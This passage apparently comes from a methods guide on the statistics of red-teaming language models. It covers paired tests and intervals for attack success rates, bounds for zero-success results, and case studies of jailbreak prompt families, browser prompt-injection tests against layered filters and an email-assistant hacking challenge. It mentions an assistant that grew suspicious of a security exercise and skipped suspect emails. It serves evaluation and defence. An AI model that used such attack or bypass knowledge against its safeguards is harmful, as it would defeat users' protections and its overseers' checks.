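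If an attacker starts afresh on every goal and new goals cost nothing, the best plan is to run each goal once and use as many goals as possible. Good goals usually cost something, because somebody has to write them and check that a helpful answer would really be harmful. The number of runs per goal that gives the lowest standard error for a fixed budget is then

R = √[(V(run)/V(goal)) × (cost of adding a goal/cost of one run)]

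With the invented variances, and at $48 per goal and $4 per run, the formula gives √(0.75 × 12), or three runs per goal. A budget of $6,000 would then cover 100 goals, for a standard error of 3.9 points. For about the same money, the standard error would be 4.3 points with one run on each of 115 goals and 4.4 points with ten runs on each of 68 goals.

Campaigns matter more when the attacker learns across goals. The table below uses the variances from the example, with a correlation of 0.1 and a budget of 2,000 runs against one model. Its standard errors apply to goals of this kind in general.

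| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 campaign, 2,000 goals | 14.5 points |
| 10 campaigns, the same 200 goals each time | 5.2 points |
| 20 campaigns, the same 100 goals each time | 4.8 points |
| 40 campaigns, the same 50 goals each time | 5.4 points |
| 20 campaigns, 100 different goals each time | 3.4 points |

If the tester has enough goals, using different ones in each campaign gives the best result. Both models should still face the same goals in each pair of campaigns. The table also assumes that the length of a campaign doesn't affect how well the attacker does. But an attacker that works through 200 goals has more to learn from than one that works through 50, so changing the length can change the ASR. It is safer to fix the length as part of the definition of the attacker, then vary the number of campaigns.

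A small pilot study can supply the variances. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways for an AI system to search for answers, and used a 96-question pilot to forecast the standard errors of three larger designs that cost about the same. The best design, with 446 questions and two searches per question, had a standard error of 1.03 points. Another, with 174 questions, two searches per question and five answers per search, had a standard error of 1.54 points. The forecasts were within 4% of the measured values.

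The same study shows that using too few repeats can give misleading estimates of variance. With two searches on each of 48 questions, differences between questions seemed to account for 70% of the variance of a single result, and differences between searches for 17%. With five searches per question, the estimates were 32% and 55%.

When comparing two models, it is most useful to measure how much the difference between them on the same goal varies. Goals that are hard for both models then contribute little variance, which makes repeats more valuable. On most of the benchmarks Wang examined, the difference varied more between repeated answers to one question than between questions. Those benchmarks measured correct answers, so a tester should check whether this also holds for attacks.

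A pilot study for a comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Decide whether the claim covers only the listed goals or others like them, and find out what the attacker keeps between goals.
2. If the attacker starts afresh each time, make five runs on each of about 50 goals against both models. If it learns, run at least five full-length campaigns against each model on the same goals. Erase the attacker's memory before each campaign, shuffle the order of the goals, and alternate between the models so that a change in the service affects both.
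3. Estimate the variances for each model and for the difference between them. If an estimate is negative, which can happen by chance, use zero in the formula, but don't take this as proof that the effect is absent.
4. Record what it costs to add a goal, a run and a campaign, including the time people spend checking verdicts.
5. Calculate the standard error for several designs within the budget. Repeat the calculation with the standard deviation between campaigns doubled, because five campaigns can easily underestimate it by that much, and choose a design that is still precise enough.

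The pilot campaigns can count towards the final result if the attacker, targets and judge stay the same and the choice of design did not depend on which model was ahead.

These calculations need more in the log than the record of each attempt. Every result should carry identifiers for its goal, run and campaign, along with the goal's position in the campaign, the random seeds, the date and the exact version of the target. The log should also contain each judge's verdicts before any averaging or voting, and a copy of the attacker's memory at the start of each campaign so that others can check that the campaigns were independent.

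## Confidence intervals and tests for the difference between models

Once a tester knows where the variation in a score comes from, they can calculate a range of plausible values for the difference between two models' scores. In an invented example, an attacker starts afresh on each of 100 goals, with the same budget against both models. It achieves 30 goals against model A and 22 against model B. These include 18 goals that it achieves against both models, 12 only against A and 4 only against B. It fails on the other 66 against both models.

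### An interval for one model

The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 21.0% to 39.0% for model A. It assumes that scores from repeated tests follow a bell curve, and it uses the observed score to estimate the standard error. Both approximations are poor when there are few goals or the score is near 0% or 100%. If an attacker achieves 1 of 20 goals, the interval runs from −5% to 15%. If the true success rate is 2%, a test with 100 goals will produce no successes 13% of the time. The interval then has zero width, so a 95% interval misses the true rate in at least 13% of tests.

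The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true rate. It contains every p for which the observed share p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where z = 1.96 and n is the number of goals. Solving for p gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The result is 21.9% to 39.6% for A, 15.0% to 31.1% for B, and 0.9% to 23.6% for 1 success in 20.

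The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. For model A, the lower limit is the true rate at which 30 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true rate at which 30 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. This method guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, but it makes them wider. The interval is 21.2% to 40.0% for A and 0.1% to 24.9% for 1 success in 20.

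*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends the usual interval for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many evaluations now have only tens or hundreds of questions. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals came close to 95% even with far fewer questions. The 92.5% is an average over true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Robust models have scores near the end of that range, where the usual interval does worst. Wilson is therefore a good default, and Clopper–Pearson suits a tester who needs guaranteed coverage.

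### Pairing by goal

Two separate intervals don't show how uncertain the difference between the scores is. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.22 × 0.78/100), or 6.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the eight-point difference is then −4 to 20 points.

But both models faced the same goals. The tester can't match an adaptive attacker's attempts one to one, but can match the outcomes on each goal. The difference on a goal is 1 if only A broke, −1 if only B broke, and 0 otherwise. The standard error comes from the variance of these differences:

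√[(0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08²)/100] = 3.9 points

The paired interval is 0.3 to 15.7 points. It is narrower than the unpaired interval because goals that were easy to achieve against one model tended to be easy against the other, with a correlation of 0.60 between outcomes. Random variation is independent between separate runs, so pairing removes only the variation due to the goals' shared difficulty. Pairing would help much less if the two models had quite different weak spots.

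A test asks how surprising the result would be if the models were equally robust. The McNemar test uses only the 16 goals on which the models differed. With equal robustness, each of these is as likely to go one way as the other, so a 12–4 split is like getting 12 heads in 16 coin tosses. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction, and testers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The available methods give conflicting answers for the same data:

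| Method | Result for A minus B |
|---|---|
| Unpaired interval | −4.1 to 20.1 points |
| Paired interval, usual formula | 0.3 to 15.7 points |
| Paired interval, Bonett–Price | −0.2 to 15.9 points |
| McNemar test, bell-curve approximation | p = 0.046 |
| McNemar test, mid-p | p = 0.049 |
| McNemar test, exact | p = 0.077 |

The exact test is stricter because 16 goals can split in only a few ways. A 12–4 split gives p = 0.077, and the next possible split, 13–3, gives p = 0.021. A tester who requires p < 0.05 therefore needs at least a 13–3 split, so the real false positive rate is 2.1% instead of 5%. The mid-p version is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed split.

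Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test's false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test's rate came closer to 5% without exceeding it. The bell-curve version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, by at most 0.4 percentage points. They recommend the mid-p test and advise against reporting the exact one.

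The Bonett–Price interval adds one goal to each of the two counts on which the models differ, and two to the total, before applying the usual paired formula. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends it together with the mid-p test for evaluations with up to 100 items. In the invented case, even these two methods disagree. The mid-p value is 0.049, just below the 0.05 threshold, but the Bonett–Price interval includes zero. If one of the 12 goals that broke only on A had held, the mid-p value would have been 0.077. The data suggest that A is less robust, but they are too weak to settle the question. The method should be chosen in advance, because a tester who picks one after seeing all six results can report either verdict.

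### Related goals, repeated runs and shared campaigns

All six results assume that the goals are independent. Goal lists often contain groups of similar requests, such as five versions of one fraud scheme, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* handles this with a clustered standard error. For paired differences d with average d̄, the formula is

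(1/n) × √[Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (d − d̄))²]

Differences within a group are summed before squaring, so they increase the standard error if they have the same sign. On three benchmarks, accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error of a single model's score by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0.

Suppose the 100 invented goals form 20 groups of five. Ten of the 12 goals that broke only on A make up two whole groups, and the other six differences are each in a different group. The standard error rises from 3.9 to 7.3 points and the interval becomes −6 to 22, because the ten goals are closer to two pieces of evidence against A than to ten. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are too small when the dataset is small, so this interval may still be too narrow.

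When each goal has several runs, the tester should calculate the share of runs that succeeded on each goal for each model, then apply the paired formula to the differences between these shares. In the invented case, the differences have a variance of about 0.154 with one run per goal. If 0.050 of this comes from the true gap varying across goals and 0.104 comes from luck in individual runs, five runs per goal would reduce the variance to 0.050 + 0.104/5, or about 0.071. An eight-point gap would then have an interval of about 2.8 to 13.2 points.

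The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. The tester draws 100 goals at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculates the gap, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Each time a goal is drawn, the tester must include all its runs on both models, since drawing individual runs would treat five runs on one goal as evidence about five goals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases. If the goals form groups, the tester should draw whole groups.

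The bootstrap is popular but can be unreliable on small samples. In Arawjo's simulations with paired yes-or-no outcomes, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items.

If the attacker uses what it learns from one goal on others, the tester has to compare whole campaigns. Suppose the tester runs five pairs of campaigns, each pair with its own goals, and finds gaps of 15, 2, 9, −3 and 17 points. The average is again eight, with a standard error of 3.8. With only five values, the multiplier from the t-distribution is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is −2.5 to 18.5 points. Because the goals change from pair to pair, this interval covers variation in goals, runs and campaigns. If all five pairs used the same goals, the interval would apply only to those goals.

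A bootstrap interval from the five pairs would be about 37% narrower than the t-interval, because the bootstrap underestimates the spread and does not correct for the small number of campaigns. It is more useful with dozens of campaigns. If every campaign covers the same goals, the tester should resample both campaigns and goals, then use the selected campaigns' results on the selected goals.

### A hierarchical model

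A hierarchical model estimates all these sources of variation at once. For a comparison of models under attack, it could be

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + α(model) + u(goal) + v(goal, model) + w(campaign)

where p is the chance that a run succeeds. The term α is the model's overall vulnerability, which is what the tester wants to compare. The others describe how easy a goal is against every model (u), how much easier it is against this one (v), and how lucky the campaign was (w). The software assumes that each of these three follows a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width. Since the left side is on a logarithmic scale, the tester should convert the result back by averaging the predicted success rates for each model over the goals.

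*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fits a model of this type to 20,812 attack results. It compares instructions given to attackers, so it treats the target models as random draws, like the goals above. A tester comparing particular targets needs a fixed α for each target.

Leaving out a random term for the individual question can undo the benefit of pairing. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 exam questions and at first included a random term only for the question's subject. The standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired analysis would give. Adding a term for the individual question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a simple paired test.

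The v term matters when each prompt is run more than once. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) accounts for repeated runs with one random term per prompt. That works if the difference between conditions is the same on every prompt. If the difference varies, extra runs on the same prompts will make the interval too narrow.

A hierarchical model can use incomplete data, such as goals with unequal numbers of runs, but it may fail without an obvious warning. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the software estimated both random terms as exactly zero, so the analysis ignored grouping. The same could happen to w if there were only a few campaigns.

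A Bayesian version avoids this by starting from a stated range of plausible values for each term. Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations with grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulated data came from the same assumptions as the analysis, which favoured the Bayesian method, but it still generally did at least as well as the usual formula when they tried mismatched assumptions. For simple paired outcomes, Arawjo found that Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage than their Bayesian method and ran much faster. The extra complexity is therefore more worthwhile for several runs or campaigns than for one run per goal.

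### Bands for a whole success curve

Testers who plot success against budget need an interval around the whole curve. He et al. resampled the goals 2,000 times, recalculated each attack's curve each time, and marked the middle 95% of results at each budget. This produces a pointwise band, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one budget. It is less likely to contain the entire true curve, because the curve can leave the band at any of the 100 budgets.

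A simultaneous band contains the whole curve with 95% probability. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) gives exact bands for a similar curve, which shows how a machine-learning method's performance improves as researchers try more settings. For an attack, ASR@b is the share of goals whose first success came by call b. The curve is therefore a cumulative distribution, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that extends √(ln 40/(2n)) on either side of it for n independent goals. For 100 goals, that is 13.6 points, compared with at most 9.8 points for a pointwise interval from the usual formula.

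To compare two models, a tester can build the band directly around the gap between their curves:

1. Resample the goals several thousand times and recalculate the gap at every budget.
2. Calculate the standard error of the gap at each budget from these results.
3. For each resample, find the budget at which the gap differs most from the original, measured in standard errors, and record that difference.
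4. Take the value c that 95% of the recorded differences stay below. The band is the original gap plus or minus c standard errors.

Very small budgets with almost no successes should be left out, since their standard errors are unreliable.

The paired interval of 0.3 to 15.7 points is valid only if the tester chose the budget before seeing the curves. A tester who looks through 100 budgets and reports the one with the largest gap will often find a "significant" difference between equally robust models. It is best to name one budget in advance for the main result and use the simultaneous band for claims about any other budget.

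### Many models and many attacks

Comparing more models makes it more likely that at least one difference will be significant by chance. Seven models, for example, make 21 pairs. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes with four equally good models and 400 shared questions, at least one of the six uncorrected tests was significant 19% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of 21 tests needs p < 0.0024. This reduced the false positives in the simulation to 4%. The Holm correction gives the same protection and sometimes finds more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient because it limits the expected share of claims that are false, rather than the chance of making any false claim.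 It suits a search for differences to investigate further, but not a published ranking in which each claim may influence a purchase. In Mandujano Reyes's exam data, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after Bonferroni or Holm.

Five attacks on seven models would give 105 pairwise comparisons, and correcting for all of them would make moderate differences hard to detect. The tester can instead name a few main comparisons in advance, such as those between models that each face the strongest attack tuned to them, and label the rest exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* similarly applies the correction to a stated list of primary tests and reports the others separately.

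In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested five defences on six models (30 combinations) with single-turn attacks, using unpaired tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The largest increase in attack success rate was on Phi-4, where it rose from 24% to 38% on 100 prompts with the SmoothLLM defence, and they attribute this increase to the defence. An unpaired test gives p = 0.03, well above the threshold of 0.0017 that a Bonferroni correction would set for 30 comparisons. A paired test could give anything from about 0.0001, if the defence only added successes, to about 0.08, if entirely different prompts succeeded with and without it. The paired result can't be calculated from the published totals, so testers should publish the outcome for every goal.

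### Claims that two models are equally robust

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally robust. The unpaired interval in the invented case includes both zero and a gap of 20 points. To claim equivalence, a tester first decides which differences are too small to matter, such as those within five points either way. The claim holds at the 5% level if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within that range. The paired 90% interval in the invented case is 1.6 to 14.4 points, so the data don't support equivalence.

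If two models are equally robust but their results differ by chance on 16% of goals, the tester needs about 550 goals for an 80% chance of showing that the models are within five points of each other.

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) instead calculates the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent. A simple Bayesian analysis of the invented case, with no prior preference for either model, gives about a 25% probability that the gap is within five points and a 75% probability that A is worse by more than that. These probabilities are more informative than "not significant", but they depend on the chosen margin.

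*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its equivalence margins in advance and compares two samples from the same model. A robustness tester can make the same kind of comparison by attacking one model twice and analysing the results as if they came from two models. If far more than 5% of these trials show a difference, the intervals are too narrow.

### How many goals to test and when to stop

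The number of goals needed depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and on V, the variance of the difference on one goal:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false positive rate and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true gap is δ. In the invented example with δ = 0.08, V is 0.382 unpaired and 0.154 paired, so the tester needs about 470 goals for an unpaired comparison or 190 for a paired one. With the original 100 goals, even a paired comparison had only about a 53% chance of detecting a true eight-point gap, so the borderline result is unsurprising.

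Small gaps take many goals to detect. A three-point gap between models that disagree on 16% of goals would take about 1,400. When new goals are scarce, more runs per goal can help. In a 198-question example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to under 8. If the attacker learns across goals, the tester has to count campaigns instead of goals. The five invented pairs above varied so much that detecting an eight-point gap would take about 11 pairs.

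The value of δ should be the smallest gap that would change a decision, not the gap seen in a small pilot, which may be large by chance.

Testers also need to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose a tester plans 100 goals but checks for significance after every 20 and stops as soon as p < 0.05. With five checks, the false positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%. One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each check, about 0.016 for five equally spaced checks. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests collecting samples until the intervals reach a width chosen beforehand. This is much safer than stopping at a significant result, because the width depends very little on which model is ahead.

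The same paper recommends declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. For two independent scores with similar standard errors, this is equivalent to requiring p < 0.006. The rule also ignores pairing. It guards against false claims but will miss many real differences.

### An audit of 21 comparisons

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent the same 250 attack prompts to seven open models and collected one response per prompt from each model. The prompts came from five families, with 50 in each: direct requests, roleplay, hypothetical framing, attempts to override the model's instructions, and disguised text. The attack set is static, so the results don't measure robustness to adaptive attackers, but the statistical problems would be the same. An attack counted as successful if a language model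 judged the response harmful or partly harmful. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on Mistral-7B and between 17.2% and 30.8% on the other six models.

The researchers compared every pair of models with a Mann–Whitney test, which for yes-or-no outcomes is practically the same as an unpaired comparison of two percentages. They found significant differences in 14 of 21 pairs and acknowledge that they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Recalculating the tests from the published percentages also gives 14. Of these, 13 remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 9 after Bonferroni or Holm. Those nine include all six pairs that include Mistral.

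The tests should have been paired because every model received the same prompts. The responses to individual prompts are available only on request, but the totals for each family limit how often two models can have differed on the same prompt. Even in the least favourable arrangement those totals allow, all nine significant differences would remain significant under a paired McNemar test with Bonferroni correction, and other pairs of models might also differ significantly.

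The grouping of prompts into families is a more serious problem. The three pairs without Mistral depend almost entirely on hypothetical framing:

| Pair | Gap, all prompts | Gap, hypothetical framing | Gap, other four families | Fully harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B | 13.6 points | 64 points | 1.0 point | 3 and 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 points | 56 points | 1.5 points | 3 and 1 |
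| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | 12.0 points | 48 points | 3.0 points | 3 and 4 |

These models clearly reacted differently to hypothetical framing, but the data don't show a general difference in robustness. A claim about attack families of this kind rests on only five observations per pair of models. The t-interval for the first gap then runs from −22 to 49 points, and the intervals for the other two gaps also include zero. All six of Mistral's intervals exclude zero, but with so few observations, none would still do so after correction for 21 comparisons.

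The last column of the table counts the responses that the judge rated harmful rather than partly harmful. On that stricter measure, the three gaps nearly disappear, but Mistral, with 22 such responses, still differs significantly after Bonferroni correction from every one of the other six models except Phi-4, which had seven. Phi-4 was also the judge, so it rated its own responses. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated its verdicts against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. They also state that they had seen the judge's results before they decided to count partly harmful responses. A tester should make that choice beforehand too.

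A second judge, based on refusal phrases, ranked Llama-3.1-8B as the most vulnerable model at 40.8%, just ahead of Mistral at 39.6%. But it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. Removing the 49 known errors lowers Llama-3.1-8B's rate to 21.2%, and a similar correction lowers Llama-3.2-3B's from 39.6% to 27.2%, which leaves Mistral clearly the most vulnerable. That conclusion is the best supported of the 14, at least for these prompts.

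The study also claims that model size doesn't predict robustness, because the correlation between size and attack success was not significant (−0.64, p = 0.12). With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a strong relationship.

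## What a result of zero successes supports

If an attack never succeeds in testing, its true success rate may still be above zero, but a tester can use the number of independent trials to calculate how high it could plausibly be. This limit applies only to attackers like the ones who took part.

### The rule of three

Suppose an attacker has the same probability p of success on each of n independent goals. The chance of no successes at all is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

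(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the success rate. The approximation is good for n above about 30. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/n.

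Hanley and Lippman-Hand proposed the rule in 1983 for medical studies in which nothing had gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths.

### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

In July 2026, Anthropic reported a test of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Professional red-teamers supplied the prompt injections, each scenario allowed ten attempts, and a program checked whether each attempt worked. No attempt succeeded when the agent ran with auto mode, which combines a filter for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/129, or 2.3%, on the chance that similar attackers would succeed within ten attempts in a new scenario of the same kind.

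Attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it would be wrong to lower the bound to 0.23% by counting all 1,290 attempts as independent trials. Without safeguards and with extended thinking on, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, or about 48, and these came from only 11 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 40 scenarios. Nine more failures in a scenario where one attempt has already failed therefore add much less evidence than failures in nine new scenarios would. The success rate per attempt can't be higher than the rate per scenario, so 2.3% is a safe upper bound for both.

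Anthropic also found no successes with extended thinking off. The two sets of results can't be combined into 258 independent trials, because both used the same 129 scenarios. Those scenarios may not be fully independent either. If, hypothetically, they consisted of 40 groups of near-copies, the upper bound would be closer to 3/40, or 7.5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. The same question applies to the browser attacks. If the program that checked them recognized only 80% of successes, the upper bound on the success rate would rise to 3/(0.8 × 129), or 2.9%.

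Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. But it is unclear from the description of the browser test whether the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode on. If they didn't, some attacks may have failed because nobody had adapted them to these safeguards. The result is therefore too weak to support The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article makes clear that the result of zero successes applies only with auto mode on.

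### How much a clean result changes the odds

The upper bound doesn't show how strongly a clean result favours one possible success rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. For no successes in n independent trials, the ratio is

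[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

where p₁ is the success rate against an unsafe model and p₀ the rate against a safe one.

Suppose a tester sends 520 harmful prompts to find out whether a model's rate of harmful responses is 0.1% or 0.05%. A model with the higher rate would produce no harmful responses 59% of the time (0.999^520), and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time (0.9995^520). A result of zero therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.77 (0.59/0.77). Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance afterwards. Reducing the odds tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts with no harmful responses, or 46,000 if both rates were ten times lower.

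A clean result is much stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on the same 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 14. Kaur concludes that at such rates a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful response. That is correct, but both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful responses in 520, so seeing only one favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven. When the higher rate is twice the lower, a single harmful response in 520 prompts counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%.

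The same formula works for adaptive attackers if a whole campaign counts as one trial. The two rates are then the shares of unsafe and safe models that the attacker breaks. Kaur expresses the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. The rates below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

| Unsafe models broken | Safe models broken | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
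|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | (0.10/0.15)^5 = 0.13 | 2.92 bits |

Both attackers break 90% of unsafe models, but the second breaks nearly as many safe ones, so its failures reveal little about whether a model is safe. One failure by the first attacker is stronger evidence of safety than five by the second. Per campaign, the first attacker provides 5.4 times as much evidence. A caption in the paper gives the difference as two orders of magnitude, which doesn't match these figures.

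Kaur warns that counting the messages within a campaign as separate trials is the easiest way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour.

In practice, the tester has to estimate both rates. The positive controls discussed earlier can supply the rate for unsafe models, but small samples leave that rate very uncertain. Suppose an attacker breaks all ten unsafe reference models. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 exactly, where p is now the chance that the attacker fails, shows that it could still fail against up to 26% of such models. If it also breaks 10% of safe models, one failed campaign may provide only 1.8 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. The rate for safe models is even harder to measure, because the tester needs models known to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for that rate, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

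### Six thousand failed emails

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an email assistant reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of 0.05% per email or 0.15% per person. The per-person bound is better because some people sent many similar emails, including one who sent 20 variations in four minutes. But different people's attempts were not independent either, because the assistant read the early emails in batches, and an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval later had it process each email in a fresh context. Around the 500th email, the assistant wrote in its memory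 that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise. According to Irarrázaval's earlier post, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), it also began skipping emails that looked like attacks and needed several restarts. An attacker might therefore have a better chance than these bounds imply against an assistant that was not expecting an attack.

The participants also had little chance to adapt. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply, because answering every email would have cost too much, and most of the attacks he saw were single attempts. He considers an exchange of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate ones. The rules on hackmyclaw (2026), the challenge's website, allowed attacks only by email and prohibited flooding the mailbox. The $1,000 prize may not have attracted people who could earn more from a working attack.

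Even with perfectly independent trials, the bound would apply only to the average success rate of people like those who took part. For example, if one attacker in 5,000 had a method that always worked and everyone else always failed, the chance that none of 2,000 randomly chosen participants had the method would be 0.9998^2,000, or 67%. The test would probably record no successes, even though the assistant had no protection against that method. Kaur makes the more general point that a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate for a different mix of inputs unless there is reason to think the two mixes are similar.

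The graphical-interface results reported by VentureBeat showed that Opus 4.6 can be broken under other conditions. After the challenge, Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection, and Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training against it is working. The challenge supports both views for one-off attacks by email, but it doesn't show how the assistant would do against a skilled attacker who can see its replies.

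### Comparing two models that both score zero

With auto mode on, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also had no failures in the 129 browser scenarios. The usual paired formula gives a gap of exactly zero between any two of these models, with no uncertainty. The Bonett–Price interval does include uncertainty here, extending 2.1 percentage points either way. The models are therefore probably within about two points of each other, but one could still be a hundred times easier to break, because true failure rates of 2% and 0.02% are both compatible with no failures in 129 scenarios.

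Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, note that the rule of three is awkward for comparisons because it compares a worst-case figure for one option with an ordinary percentage for another. They suggest estimating the rate as 2/(5n) when n trials produce no events, and as the observed share otherwise. In one example, a hospital had two incidents in 500 tube insertions, then none in 125 after changing its procedure. The estimates are 0.4% before and 0.32% after, which they interpret as a sign of lower risk. But if the risk had stayed at 0.4%, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no incidents in 125 insertions. When there are no events, the estimate depends only on n, so two models with no successful attacks on the same scenarios still tie, and a model tested on more scenarios looks safer for that reason alone.

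To separate the models, a tester needs a harder test. One option is to switch off a safeguard. Anthropic's results with extended thinking on show how much this can reveal:

| Model | Scenarios broken, auto mode | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 129 | 9 of 129 | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 3.70% |
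| Claude Mythos 5 | 0 of 129 | 71 of 129 | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 129 | 81 of 129 | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 depends far more on auto mode than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 does, so an attacker who bypassed auto mode would probably succeed much more often against Mythos 5. The table doesn't show which model is safest with auto mode on. The single success against Opus 4.8 doesn't settle this, because the result of one scenario could easily be due to chance.

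Allowing more attempts can also separate models that look the same after a few. On the indirect prompt injection benchmark described earlier, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. At these rates, a test of 129 independent scenarios would have no successes 52% of the time for Opus 4.8 and 77% for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 5.5% and 2.0%, so attacks would succeed in about seven of the 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and fewer than three for Opus 5.

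If extra attempts don't help, the tester can use stronger attackers or adapt the attacks to the full set of safeguards. Anthropic retired an older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases and the results no longer distinguished them.

Even when no attack fully succeeds, partial successes can be informative. For the email agent described at the beginning, the tester could record whether it opened the private document, drafted a message to the stranger or tried to send it. With auto mode, the tester could record how many attacks got past the filter and were stopped only by the classifier. Anthropic designed these two layers to fail independently. With a hypothetical miss rate of 10% for each layer, 1% of attacks would get past both if the failures were independent, but up to 10% would if the same attacks fooled both. The tester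 should define partial successes before the test and report them separately from full successes, because a model that often takes the first step towards a forbidden action may never complete it.

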